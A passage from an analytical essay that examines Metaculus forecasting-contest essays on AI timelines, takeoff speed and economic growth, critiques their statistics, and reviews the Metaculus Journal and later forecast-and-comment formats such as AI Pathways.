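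His essay also gave forecasts for three linked questions about when yearly GWP growth would exceed 6%, 10% and 30%. He considered sustained growth of 10% a year roughly equivalent to a new phase. He put the chance of growth above 6% without a new phase at about 15%. For all three questions, he took the outside view and moved it slightly towards earlier dates to account for what was known about AI.

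### Can two past phases support a forecast?

Erdil could reasonably have made several choices in the calculation differently. He might have used a uniform prior, which treats all values of $\lambda$ as equally likely. He might also have used Hanson's four-phase model, which fits the estimates of past output almost as well as the three-phase one. It adds a phase from 1730 to 1903, in which output doubled every 58 years. That phase lasted only 3.2 doublings, compared with 8.7 for foraging, 7.5 for farming and at least 6.3 for the current phase in the same model. Hanson found the four-phase model hard to interpret and preferred three phases.

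Erdil himself tried a Pareto distribution, which allows for occasional phases of enormous length. The same steps produce these results:

| Assumption | Ends within two doublings | Median further doublings | Bayes factor for even odds on two doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's exponential model | 14% | 11 | 6 |
| Same model, uniform prior | 20% | 7 | 4 |
| Hanson's version with a fourth phase | 20% | 7 | 4 |
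| Pareto distribution | 5% | 175 | 20 |

Erdil rejected the Pareto version because growth on that scale is probably physically impossible. After 175 doublings, the economy would be more than $10^{52}$ times its present size. His objection seems right, but it means he chose the distribution partly by whether its forecasts were believable.

The count of 10 doublings so far matters less. Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* put it at a bit over nine in 2004. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists the dates at which world output doubled, and by those dates it has doubled only about seven times since 1765. With seven doublings instead of 10, the chance of a transition within the next two doublings is 15%.

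A more serious objection is that the exponential distribution makes a phase that has lasted 10 doublings no more likely to end than one that has just begun. Yet foraging and farming lasted almost the same number of doublings, which would happen only about 9% of the time if phase lengths were exponentially distributed. If phases typically last around eight doublings, the industrial phase is overdue to end.

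In Hanson's preferred model, the industrial phase would have ended in 1976 or 1996 if it had lasted as many doublings as one of the earlier phases. He predicted in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that within a century or so the economy would change in under five years to doubling every month or faster. Erdil's formula gives only a 29% chance of any transition within a century. Two data points are too few to show which of them is right. Erdil also tried a gamma distribution, which can represent phases with a typical length. He reported, without giving figures, that the results were "somewhat more pessimistic" than his main ones but not very different.

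### Did the phases exist?

Some LessWrong readers doubted that history has phases. One argued that the word "phase" makes three loosely related periods look like the product of a single law, and that "epochs" would be less misleading. Erdil conceded that the essay alone didn't justify the word. He said he relied on more detailed historical evidence, such as the fact that urbanisation and falling birth rates arrived together with industry. He also thought that a forecaster needs some model, and that a weak one could be used to correct others he trusted less.

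Other readers favoured the view that growth has accelerated continuously. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* says that modern growth is much faster than anything before it, and that either steady acceleration or a new kind of growth could explain this. One commenter favoured a theory in which more people produce more ideas, which support more people. Erdil objected that, on that theory, the Industrial Revolution should have begun in China or India, not in Britain and the Netherlands.

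Another commenter cited estimates that the British economy grew by 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781. At that rate it would have doubled about every century, long before most factories existed, while other farming societies took more than a thousand years to double. If industry was a new phase, it is hard to say when it began. Erdil had said that continuous acceleration looked obviously wrong to him, but he agreed that these figures counted against his view and that the evidence was less clear than he had thought.

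Continuous acceleration doesn't fit the facts well either. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Roodman says his model predicts much less growth than occurred between 1820 and 1913 and more than has occurred since 1990. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the past half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend. The data for earlier periods are too poor to settle the question. Commenting on the EA Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman said the data were so bad that sophisticated mathematics might not give more insight than verbal argument.

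The commenter who brought up the British figures suggested a test. Each side would write down a model that assigns probabilities to future growth, fit it to history up to some date, and score its forecasts for the following century with a logarithmic rule, as Metaculus scores its users. Erdil thought the comparison would be interesting, but he suspected that the accelerating model might score higher and still be bad at predicting the rare jumps he cared about.

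### Do the two essays fit together?

*Phase transitions and AGI* seems to estimate the wait for AGI, and *Hyperbolic takeoff* the speed of the takeoff afterwards. The 90-fold larger economy in *Hyperbolic takeoff* is 6.5 doublings away. Erdil doesn't explain the 90-fold figure, but 6.5 is close to the median of seven doublings that he gives in *Phase transitions and AGI* for a 10% chance of a transition per doubling. Together, the essays describe a future in which AGI arrives late and then transforms the economy within months. The three-month takeoff depends on the long wait, because an earlier AGI would start from a smaller economy.

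But the essays rely on different accounts of past growth. *Hyperbolic takeoff* gets $B=0.5$ from a model in which growth has accelerated continuously for 12,000 years. If that model is right, there are no separate phases whose doublings can be counted, and the wait may be short. Roodman's median date for the explosion is 2047. If history consisted of separate phases of steady growth, the long wait is more plausible, but Roodman's fit no longer gives a reason to expect $B=0.5$ from AI.

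## What did the other three winning essays argue?

Ege Erdil built his own models, but Metaculus had also asked entrants to take its existing AI forecasts and "assemble these into a coherent view of the future of AI". Marius Hobbhahn tried this for the speed of takeoff and found that the forecasts weren't consistent with each other.

### Does Metaculus expect a fast takeoff?

In the Metaculus essay *Will transformative AI come with a bang?*, Hobbhahn wrote that people in the early days of AI safety mostly expected AI to improve itself explosively. The steadier progress of deep learning had since persuaded some of them that AI would keep improving gradually. He didn't think this made safety less important, but he thought it might be harder to convince people of the danger if each system was only slightly better than the last.

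He defined a fast takeoff, "somewhat arbitrarily", as less than two years between AGI and superintelligence, an AI better than humans at practically everything. He called anything longer a slow takeoff, and treated AGI and transformative AI as roughly the same thing. He had considered several other definitions, including a 30% jump in world output, a 30% jump in automation or a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, each within a year of transformative AI, but found problems with all of them. The output definition is circular if transformative AI is itself defined by its effect on growth, as some people define it, and AI systems with narrow abilities might achieve the other two.

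These are the main community predictions he compared, as they stood in early 2022:

| Question | Community prediction |
|---|---|
| When will an AI pass the easier AGI test? | 2042 |
| When will an AI pass the harder AGI test? | 2057 |
| How long from AGI to superintelligence? (two questions) | 13.5 months; 7.15 months |
| Will GWP grow 30% in any of the 15 years after transformative AI? | 70% |
| When will GWP growth average over 6% for ten years? | 2081 |
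| When will GWP be 30% above every earlier year? | 2098 |
| When will GWP growth average over 10% for ten years? | 2131 |
| When will an AI win a Nobel Prize? | 2192 |
| When will large-scale automation happen? | 2224 |

Metaculus forecasters predicted a fast takeoff when asked directly how long it would last, but Hobbhahn thought most of the other forecasts pointed to a slow one. He argued that if AGI led to superintelligence within two years, the forecast dates for AGI and explosive growth should be close together, but they were often 50 years or more apart. He also expected that in a fast takeoff, an AI would pass the harder AGI test much less than 15 years after the easier one.

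He gave little weight to the Nobel forecast, because there are few prizes, they lag behind the science and they follow archaic rules. The forecasts for the two questions about superintelligence are also inconsistent, because the questions are almost the same but one median is nearly twice the other.

### Do the medians contradict each other?

Hobbhahn saw "a clear contradiction" in the forecasts. Superintelligence is a much higher bar than the harder AGI test, so a superintelligence should pass that test easily. But the forecasts put superintelligence 13.5 months after 2042, which is in 2043, about 14 years before forecasters expected any AI to pass the harder test. He compared this to predicting that a human would reach Mars before one reached the stratosphere.

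However, medians don't add up in this way. Imagine three forecasters, each of whom expects one definite future:

| Forecaster | Easier AGI test | Gap | Superintelligence and harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2030 | 1 year | 2031 |
| Ben | 2042 | 15 years | 2057 |
| Cara | 2070 | 1 year | 2071 |

Each of the three forecasters is consistent, but their medians are 2042 for the easier test, one year for the gap and 2057 for the harder test, almost the same combination that Hobbhahn found contradictory. The table could also describe one person who thinks these three futures are equally likely. That person would give a fast takeoff a two-thirds chance, so the 15 years between the AGI medians are poor evidence for a slow takeoff.

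To find a real contradiction, let $E$ be the date of the easier test, $H$ the date of the harder test and $G$ the gap between AGI and superintelligence. Hobbhahn's assumption is that $H$ can't be later than $E+G$. So if $H$ is later than 2057, then for any length of time $d$, either $E$ is later than $2057-d$ or $G$ is longer than $d$. This gives

$$P(H>2057)\le P(E>2057-d)+P(G>d).$$

The left side is one half because 2057 is the median. If we set $d$ to the median gap of 13.5 months, the last term is also one half, and the inequality holds whatever forecasters believe about the easier test. The medians are in tension, but they aren't enough to prove a contradiction. To prove one, we would need a $d$ for which the right side is less than one half. Finding it would require the full probability distributions, and Hobbhahn gives only the medians.

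With $d$ at two years, his own dividing line, the inequality does constrain forecasts about takeoff. If forecasters gave a 35% chance that no AI would pass the easier test until after 2055, they would have to give a slow takeoff at least a 15% chance. Someone whose median forecast for the gap is about a year could accept that without difficulty.

Hobbhahn's assumption could also be wrong. A superintelligence might be able to pass the harder test before anyone has organised it, so the test could come after superintelligence.

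He suggested three explanations. Forecasters might have reasoned from the details of AI on some questions and taken an outside view on others. Different people might have answered different questions. Or each person's forecasts might be consistent even though the combined forecasts aren't, as with Ann, Ben and Cara.

Some forecasts may also have received little attention. Steven0461, another of the winners, noted in a LessWrong comment (collected in *All of steven0461's Comments + Replies*) that one Metaculus question had attracted only three comments in a month. He thought such questions could give a reasonable ballpark estimate, but he wouldn't read much into it if this one's forecast failed to move. If forecasters updated one of Hobbhahn's AGI questions more diligently than the other, that alone could have moved the two medians apart. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI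 timelines?*, the medians had fallen to 2028 and 2040 by the end of October 2022, still 12 years apart.

### What do the growth forecasts add?

The growth questions allow a stricter test than the one Hobbhahn tried. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that no year of 30% growth would occur in the 15 years after transformative AI, and a 50% chance that no such year would occur by 2098. If transformative AI arrived by 2083, its 15 years would be over by 2098. So if no such year occurs by 2098, either transformative AI didn't arrive by 2083, or it did and 15 years passed without that growth. The second case has at most a 30% chance, which leaves at least 20% for transformative AI arriving after 2083 or never.

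If the effect on growth doesn't depend on the date, the minimum rises to 29%, because $0.7\times0.71\approx0.5$. One could check whether the forecasters whose median for the easier AGI test was 2042 also gave a 29% chance to dates after 2083. If they didn't, the forecasts conflict, though this depends on Hobbhahn's decision to treat AGI and transformative AI as the same thing.

He thought that the 70% forecast should have been close to 100% if people firmly expected a fast takeoff. But he admitted that it wasn't strong evidence either way. AI might not pursue human goals and so might not raise growth, or it might raise growth to a steady 20% a year and never reach 30%. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a fast takeoff would bring a year of 30% growth with a probability of 75%, and a slow one with a probability of 50%. If she is 80% confident of a fast takeoff, her forecast is

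$$0.80\times0.75+0.20\times0.50=0.70.$$

If she is only 20% confident, it is 55%. Her belief about takeoff has changed completely, and her answer to the growth question has moved by 15 percentage points.

The order of the growth forecasts is also odd, although Hobbhahn doesn't mention it. Forecasters expected a year of 30% growth by 2098, but didn't expect a decade averaging 10% until 2131. Three years of 30% growth would bring a decade's average above 10% even if the economy grew by only 3% in each of the other seven. Perhaps forecasters thought a boom might end after a year or two, or the questions attracted different people. As with the AGI dates, we can't tell the reason from the medians alone.

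Hobbhahn's remaining evidence was a community prediction of 68% on a question about deep learning, apparently whether AGI will come from it. He argued that deep learning improves fairly regularly with more data, larger models and more computing power, and that shortages of these would prevent a rapid takeoff. He added, with less confidence, that AI systems learning from their errors might have to wait for feedback from the real world. But regular progress can still be fast. In Erdil's *Hyperbolic takeoff*, growth can explode within months without any sudden jumps.

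Hobbhahn concluded that most of the predictions, taken together, were "mild evidence against fast takeoffs". This seems to give the indirect questions too much weight, since he had already found reasons to discount several of them. His other conclusion, that small differences in wording can lead to very different forecasts, is easier to defend.

### Did progress surprise the forecasters?

AABoyles began his Metaculus essay, *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, with a tweet by Miles Brundage of OpenAI about tasks that had once been very difficult for AI. Metaculus users had made forecasts about almost all of them. If progress had generally surprised these forecasters, AABoyles reasoned, people should expect transformative AI sooner. He went through Brundage's five milestones and added four of his own:

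| Milestone | What forecasters expected | What had happened by early 2022 | Surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *StarCraft* | A win over a professional in 18 months, later 6 | AlphaStar won in January 2019 | Yes |
| Poker with three or more players | About even odds on a 2016 question | AI succeeded two years after the deadline | No |
| Protein folding | Near certainty of a score of 90 by 2031 | AlphaFold 2 scored 87 | No |
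| Winograd puzzles | Little progress, then a lot the next year | Organisers cancelled both competitions | No |
| Images from text | An AI-credited comic, at a date that kept moving closer | OpenAI had released DALL-E 2 | "Kinda" |
| Writing code | Success fairly soon | Success came sooner | Yes |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Success about two and a half years earlier | No AI had met the conditions | Not yet known, "probably not" |
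| Physical tasks | No Lego assembly or football wins for some years | Robots lagged far behind people | Not yet known |
| School tests | Failure at fifth-grade level soon, success at a much higher level three years later | Both questions were open | Not yet known |

He used "predicted date got closer to present" as a stand-in for surprise, and called this extremely simplistic. Taken literally, it doesn't work, because a forecast of 2030 gets closer every year even if nobody changes their mind. To suggest surprise, the predicted date itself has to move earlier, say from 2030 to 2027. Even then, the cause may be a few new forecasters with different opinions.

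He applied this definition only to images. The forecast was about when *Shonen Jump*, a Japanese comics magazine, would publish work credited to an AI. AABoyles pointed out that the technology already existed and that the outcome depended on whether the magazine used and credited it. He still counted the earlier date as a partial surprise.

For *StarCraft*, he compared the forecast with the outcome. Shortly before the contest in which DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional player, forecasters expected such a win in 18 months. But a median doesn't tell us how surprising an early win was. Suppose forecasters thought the win equally likely in every month for as long as it hadn't happened, the same assumption that Erdil made about doublings in *Phase transitions and AGI*. A median of 18 months then implies a chance of

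$$1-2^{-3/18}\approx11\%$$

that the win comes within three months. This would be a surprise, but good forecasters should expect about one such surprise in nine milestones.

The same assumption explains why, on a later question about when AI would dominate *StarCraft*, the predicted date always seemed to be seven months away, which puzzled AABoyles. If a forecaster thinks the chance of success is about 9% every month, her median should stay seven months ahead after each month without success. After 21 such months, though, she should start to doubt the 9%, because at that rate the chance of waiting that long was only one in eight.

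AABoyles's three "No" verdicts don't mean forecasters saw the progress coming. He thought Metaculus had asked about protein folding too late for anyone to be surprised, because AlphaFold's rapid rise had left little room for improvement in the score used, which measures how closely a predicted structure matches the real one. Forecasts on poker had been near the middle of the probability range, so he thought neither outcome would have surprised forecasters. Metaculus nevertheless wrote in its summary of the winning essays that forecasters had anticipated progress in both fields.

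For the Winograd puzzles, AABoyles had to guess how AI would have done in competitions that never took place. Results on GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes a Winograd test, had improved a lot, so he thought the speed of progress was unlikely to have surprised anyone. He already knew the later GLUE results when he judged what would have surprised people in 2019 and 2020, so hindsight could easily have influenced his judgment.

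His treatment of *Montezuma's Revenge* is harder to justify. He recorded the surprise as "Don't Know Yet, but probably not", although the predicted date had passed two and a half years earlier. The best system he could find didn't quite search every room, and it needed 1.2 billion frames of play, 24 times the 50 million that one of the questions allowed. AlphaStar's win at *StarCraft* came 6 to 18 months before the predicted date, and he counted that as a surprise. By the same standard, the slow progress on *Montezuma's Revenge* had already surprised forecasters. He acknowledged this at the end of the essay but didn't change the table.

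He was most confident about code. Forecasters had expected AI to learn programming fairly soon, and OpenAI's Codex did so even earlier. He didn't state the predicted date, though. He also thought Codex could rarely produce working code for anything complicated, so the "Yes" depends on how simple a program is allowed to be. He had also entered his own forecast on a harder programming question, where he thought the community was too pessimistic.

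He noticed that the two forecasts about school tests together implied an improvement of about seven grade levels in three years, which he called a radical prediction. This inference may have the same weakness as Hobbhahn's about the AGI tests, because it also comes from comparing two separate questions.

### How much can a count of surprises show?

Brundage's list was bound to favour early successes. Suppose perfectly calibrated forecasters gave ten milestones a median date of 2022, and AI reached five before 2022 and five afterwards. Someone who listed AI's achievements at the start of 2022 would find only the five that came early, and might conclude that the forecasters had underestimated the pace of AI progress, although they had made no systematic error. AABoyles reduced this problem by adding milestones that AI had not reached, but he marked most of them as undecided.

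He acknowledged many of these weaknesses. He hadn't set a threshold for surprise in advance, and he warned readers not to conclude from the two clear cases that forecasters were surprised a third of the time. He thought the important point was that progress had surprised them at all, because if narrow AI systems could surprise forecasters, general ones probably could too.

This is true, but it doesn't support his earlier suggestion that surprises should make people expect transformative AI sooner. Even a well-calibrated forecaster who gives events a 10% chance will see some of them happen. Early surprises are evidence for shorter timelines only if they outnumber late ones by more than chance would explain. AABoyles noted that a well-calibrated forecaster should be too early about as often as too late. To test this, he would have needed the probability forecasters had given each milestone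 of happening by the date it did. Probabilities near 5% would suggest that progress was faster than they expected, and probabilities near 95% that it was slower. Prieto later looked for such bias in the AI tournament's forecasts, using questions that Metaculus had chosen before anyone knew the answers.

AABoyles ended by arguing that society has to prepare for a sudden transformation before it occurs, so if nobody knows when that will be, the best time to prepare is probably now. Uncertainty about the date isn't quite enough to support this conclusion. Suppose that waiting five years would make preparation cheaper and better informed, but that there is a 5% chance of a transformation arriving too soon for the later preparation to help. Preparing now is then better only if 5% of the harm it would prevent exceeds the benefits of waiting. Someone who thinks the harm would be enormous will agree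 with AABoyles, but mostly because of the size of the harm rather than uncertainty about the date.

### What if transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2050?

Steven0461, whose LessWrong profile gives his name as Steven K, has worked on AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about the risks of AI. According to Metaculus, his winning essay sketches a dozen plausible futures without transformative AI by 2050 and assesses how likely each one is. Metaculus named his three most likely scenarios:

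- Hard AI, in which a transformative model needs much more computing power than the baseline estimate (21%);
- Stabilized World, in which regulators and others coordinate to prevent or delay major investment in advanced AI (16%);
- Ruined World, in which a catastrophe comes first (14%).

These percentages assume that transformative AI has not arrived by 2050. They add up to 51%, so if his dozen scenarios cover every possibility, the other nine share 49%, an average of about 5% each. He gives even the most likely scenario only about a one in five chance. Stabilized World and Ruined World, the scenarios in which deliberate restraint or disaster prevents transformative AI, have a combined probability of less than a third.

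To find a scenario's overall chance, a reader has to multiply the essay's figure by her own estimate of the chance that transformative AI won't arrive by 2050. People disagreed widely about that chance. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a group of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave only about a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. If the remaining 79% is used as the chance of no transformative AI by 2050, Hard AI has an overall chance of about 17%. For someone who puts the chance of no transformative AI by then at only 10%, Hard AI's overall chance is about 2%.

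Steven0461 took part in that tournament and doubted that most of the superforecasters had studied the arguments in depth. He wrote that "barely any arguing happened" in his subgroup. Metaculus users have since moved much further in the opposite direction from the superforecasters. In Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024), 99 forecasters gave a 5% chance of reaching 2050 with neither AGI nor a major global conflict.

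The percentages should change with a reader's timeline, even though they are conditional on no transformative AI by 2050. Suppose one reader accepts Steven0461's figures and puts the chance of no transformative AI by 2050 at 50%. His overall chances are then 8% for Stabilized World, 7% for Ruined World and 35% for everything else. A second reader might agree about the 8% and the 7% but think that AI is much easier to build, and so give everything else only 10%. Her chance of no transformative AI is then 25%, so her conditional chances should be $8/25=32\%$ for Stabilized World and $7/25=28\%$ for Ruined World. Together, the two scenarios come to 60% for her and 30% for the first reader, although both readers agree about how likely regulators are to stop AI and how likely a catastrophe is to come first.

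The scenarios can also overlap. If transformative AI needs far more computing power than people expected, and governments also restrict investment, that future fits both Hard AI and Stabilized World. Expensive AI might even make restrictions easier, because fewer companies could afford to build it. For the probabilities to add up, each such future must belong to only one scenario. Otherwise, people in 2050 could agree on everything that had happened and still disagree about which of steven0461's forecasts was right.

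## What did the Metaculus Journal publish on AI, and what followed it?

The AI contest lasted about ten weeks, while the Metaculus Journal published essays for more than two and a half years. AI seems to have been a minor subject in the Journal, since only two of the 20 essays that Metaculus recorded as a podcast in 2022 were about it.

Metaculus ran the Journal from September 2021 to April 2024 and keeps 82 items in its archive, an average of between two and three a month. It gives no reason for the closure on the archive page. In its FAQ, Metaculus still invites writers to send a CV, a writing sample and two pitches to a staff member named Christian. It doesn't name an editor or mention a fee there, but it advertised for paid essayists in October 2021, so it probably paid at least some contributors. The Journal's contributors included specialists, such as the space systems engineer Kostas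 Konstantinidis, and experienced forecasters, such as Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster who had worked for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

Metaculus planned to release one recording a week. It kept roughly to this schedule from April to July 2022, then released three more at increasing intervals, the last in October. Six of the 20 essays were about biology, medicine or the food supply, and four were about nuclear risk or the war in Ukraine. If the whole archive had the same mix, about eight of its 82 items would be about AI. But the Journal continued for 18 months after the last recording, and OpenAI released ChatGPT early in that period, so a larger share of the later items may be about AI.

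Metaculus recorded two essays on AI, one about policy and the other about a technical question. None of its recordings dealt with the risks of AI, although some covered nuclear war, crop disease and the worst population crashes in history. Two other pieces on Metaculus looked back at AI forecasts, but they may not have belonged to the Journal. Marius Hobbhahn published *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?* on 10 April 2022, according to the EA Forum. This was six days before the contest's deadline, so the piece may have been a second entry. Metaculus analysed its own record in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*.

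### Does an explanation make an AI worth trusting?

The policy essay, *Explainable AI and Trust Issues* (neilenatarajan, 2022), distinguished between trusting an AI system and having good reason to trust it. It took its definition of trustworthiness from Jacovi and colleagues, who consider a system trustworthy with respect to a "contract" if it can keep that contract. For example, the contract of a system that recommends films is to recommend good ones. People can trust a system that doesn't keep its contract or distrust one that does.

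Researchers in explainable AI try to show people why a system made a decision. In many of their methods, a separate program produces an explanation afterward, without looking inside the model or changing its output. neilenatarajan pointed out that such an explanation can increase people's trust in the system but cannot make it more trustworthy.

He found a related problem in Tim Miller's research on what makes an explanation satisfying. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They prefer a few selected reasons to a complete list, and causes to statistics. They also expect the explanation to take account of what they already believe. But a satisfying explanation can be a poor guide to whether the decision was right. If a lender's model rejects an applicant because of 40 small factors, the explanation the applicant likes best will probably mention only one or two.

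Suppose a model makes 100 loan decisions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a loan officer can overrule it. Each time she does, she either corrects a mistake or introduces one.

| Explanations | Right decisions she accepts | Wrong decisions she accepts | Right results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 |
| Persuasive | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 77 |
| Informative | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 92 |

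The persuasive explanations help somewhat, because the officer had been overruling too many right decisions. But she now accepts 95% of the model's decisions whether they are right or wrong, and the lender would get 80 right results by using the model without her. Only the informative explanations help her tell good decisions from bad ones. neilenatarajan wanted researchers to work on this and on making the systems more reliable.

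The rest of his essay compares laws. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, mentions a right to an explanation of automated decisions only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. His conclusion that the EU had no binding rule on the subject was too strong, since binding articles of the GDPR entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed about how much explanation that required. In the United States, lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit and can't simply say that a computer decided. French administrators must disclose the data, the parameters and their weights, the operations performed, and the part the algorithm played, even if a person made the final decision.

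He considered the French law the most mature of these. If Miller is right, it is also the one that requires the kind of explanation people find least satisfying, because a list of weights is neither selective nor causal. This fits his view that satisfying explanations can mislead, although he didn't make the connection himself.

He promised in his introduction to forecast outcomes relevant to explainable AI. But his text contains no probabilities, names no linked questions and never uses a forecast as a premise, so a reader could remove any embedded forecasts without affecting the argument. This is understandable for his main conclusion, because no event could resolve the question of what researchers ought to study.

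His reasons for worrying did involve a prediction, though. He reported that Christoph Molnar, who wrote a textbook on the subject, expected tools for interpreting AI to speed up its adoption. If explanations persuade people to adopt untrustworthy AI systems, the size of that speedup matters a great deal to his argument. He could have given a numerical estimate of it, or of the chance that a second EU country would pass a law like the French one.

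### Could a forecast test a theory of perception?

*Action Ontologies, Computer Ontologies* (2022), a technical essay by Jacob Falkovich, who blogged as Putanumonit, opens with a ripe tomato on a table. Falkovich used the example to argue that the brain must do more than decode the light it receives. On the common view, the brain works out simple features such as colour and shape from the light reaching the eye and combines them into a tomato. Falkovich objected that this light changes greatly with distance, angle and lighting, while the tomato keeps looking red, round and a few inches across. White paper likewise looks white by candlelight, although it is reflecting orange light.

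Metaculus filed the essay under topics including robotics, Tesla, predictive coding and affordances. Predictive coding is the theory that the brain constantly guesses what is in front of it and uses the senses to correct its guesses. Affordances are the actions an object makes possible, such as pulling a door by its handle.

His argument about the tomato doesn't depend on a forecast, because nobody can settle how the brain perceives colour by waiting until 2030. A forecast could at most test a consequence of the theory. For example, someone who thinks computers need to act in the world before they can see it properly might expect self-driving cars to arrive late. But the cars could also be late because of regulation or the price of sensors, so a correct forecast would be weak evidence for the theory.

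Metaculus shows one comment under Falkovich's essay and none under neilenatarajan's, so there is little sign that its forecasters argued with either of them.

Other Journal writers gave forecasts a larger role. Near the start of his essay on the icy moons of the outer solar system, Konstantinidis listed the questions that "grounded" it. De Neufville forecast how the war in Ukraine would end, and six weeks later Metaculus released a reading of a second essay with updated forecasts. A reader can compare two essays like these to see which arguments the writer dropped when the facts changed. Writers in the AI contest couldn't edit their entries, so a reader would have to look elsewhere to see whether they had changed their minds.

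### Who writes the arguments now?

Metaculus said in its FAQ that it planned to hold fortified essay contests regularly. In most of its later AI projects, though, someone outside Metaculus writes the argument, Metaculus turns parts of it into questions, and users forecast and comment on them.

The questions in Metaculus' *Forecast in the Understanding AI Series With Timothy B. Lee*, for example, come from a technology journalist's newsletter. Another series is about AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027. This leads to explosive growth in AI's abilities and an arms race between the United States and China. Metaculus wrote questions about AI capabilities, the race and government oversight, with advice from the scenario's authors, and invited users to suggest others.

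This arrangement spares Metaculus from having to persuade good forecasters to become good writers, as it did with the essays, because Lee and AI 2027 already had readers. But the writers no longer have to defend the forecasts. If users give one of AI 2027's milestones a 10% chance, its writers can ignore them, whereas a contest entrant had to include at least three forecasts in her essay and explain them.

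The main formats differ in how much room they leave for an argument, and in who decides which arguments people see:

| Format | Length | What the writer gains | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest essay | Up to 3,000 words, plus 500 for notes | $500 to $2,250 for the winners | Three judges |
| Journal essay | 7 to 57 minutes when read aloud | A fee, in at least some cases | Metaculus |
| AI Pathways comments | Comments on set questions | A share of $5,000 for eight people | Foresight Institute chose the scenarios |
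| Top Comments of the Week | One comment | Publicity | Readers, by voting |
| Key factor | A short label | A better chance of a top comment | Readers, by voting |

### Can forecasts test a scenario?

AI Pathways is the closest of these to the old contest, because it pays people to give their reasons. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, published two scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. In one, people get many of the benefits they hope for from AGI by building powerful "tool AI", which assists them and has little ability to act by itself. In the other, called "d/acc" (decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration), many groups develop technologies for coordination and defence, with no single authority in charge.

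Petrini and Erkers interviewed experts and revised the reports after several rounds of feedback. Each scenario had 13 named contributors, including Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre for tool AI and Deger Turan of Metaculus for d/acc. The scenarios probably received much more expert criticism before publication than the contest essays, which people wrote alone and under a word limit. But the experts saw the scenarios before Metaculus users could forecast anything, so the forecasts couldn't shape the argument as they could in a fortified essay.

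Metaculus published questions about milestones in the two scenarios, and Foresight Institute offered a total of $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments on them. The average prize was $625, compared with $1,300 for a contest essay. Foresight didn't name the judges in its announcement, which was published before the comments came in and so can't show who won or whether the money attracted good arguments.

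There is also a difficulty with the questions. Petrini and Erkers wrote scenarios that are plausible "given specific conditions", and a forecast of whether a milestone will happen mixes the scenario with the chance that those conditions hold. Suppose a forecaster gives governments a 10% chance of restricting autonomous AI. If they do, she thinks that tool AI has a 60% chance of reaching some milestone by 2035, and if they don't, 5%. Her forecast for the milestone is

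$$0.10\times0.60+0.90\times0.05=0.105.$$

Despite the 10.5% figure, she agrees with the scenario's central claim that restricting autonomous AI would make the milestone much more likely.

Metaculus has a question type that would show this, called a conditional pair. It links two yes-or-no questions, a parent and a child, and forecasters give the probability that the child resolves Yes if the parent resolves Yes and if it resolves No. Our forecaster would enter 60% and 5%. Once the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the forecast for the outcome that didn't happen and scores the other as usual. The imaginary essayist who based her forecast of weakly general AI on the supply of computer chips could enter her 85% and 35% in the same way, and Metaculus would then score a step of her argument as well as its conclusion.

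If the condition in a conditional pair is unlikely, Metaculus will probably never score the forecast for the case the scenario describes. On an ordinary question scored with the natural logarithm, a forecaster who believes 60% but enters 90% loses about 0.31 on average. If the condition has only a 10% chance of holding, her average loss is 0.03, so she has little reason to think hard about that forecast.

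The other weakness is that a conditional forecast doesn't show what causes what. In its FAQ, Metaculus uses the example of whether it will rain tomorrow if it rains today. Rain tomorrow is more likely if it rains today, mainly because the same weather causes both. Similarly, governments might restrict autonomous AI only after tool AI had already proved useful. The milestone would then be much more likely in worlds with restrictions, even if the restrictions did nothing to cause it.

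For competing scenarios, Metaculus also offers multiple-choice questions, in which a forecaster's probabilities must add up to 100%. One of them, *Which AI world will come to pass before 2050?*, resolves to whichever scenario for the arrival of advanced AI occurs first. This rule would prevent some of the overlaps that affected steven0461's essay, because two scenarios rarely occur on the same day. It wouldn't help with his Hard AI and Stabilized World scenarios, which both describe why advanced AI has not arrived. Neither can come first, because a failure to arrive has no date.

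### How do readers choose the best reasons?

Contest judges had to read every entry, but Metaculus couldn't ask anyone to read every comment on its site, so it uses readers' votes to choose its Top Comments of the Week. It puts three kinds of votes on a common scale and gives 40% of the weight to ordinary upvotes, 40% to votes from readers who say a comment changed their mind, and 20% to votes on key factors. Comments that do well on more than one measure get a bonus.

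A commenter can attach several key factors, such as a war over Taiwan, to a comment. Readers rate each factor's impact as low (2), moderate (3) or high (5). Metaculus averages the ratings for each factor and adds up the averages.

This gives commenters a reason to list too many factors. A comment with three factors that every reader rates as low scores 6, more than the 5 for a comment with one factor that every reader rates as high. The formula also counts the size of each vote but not its direction. If half the readers think a war would greatly speed up AI and the other half think it would greatly delay it, the factor gets the full 5 points. That makes some sense, since such a disagreement deserves attention, but the points don't reflect which side has the better reasons. Key factors have only a fifth of the weight, so these flaws probably don't change many results.

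Votes for changing someone's mind matter more, and they favour one-sided comments, as did the original rule of the Impactful Forecasting Prize, which its organisers later changed. On Metaculus, a balanced comment that informs readers without changing their minds has to rely on upvotes.

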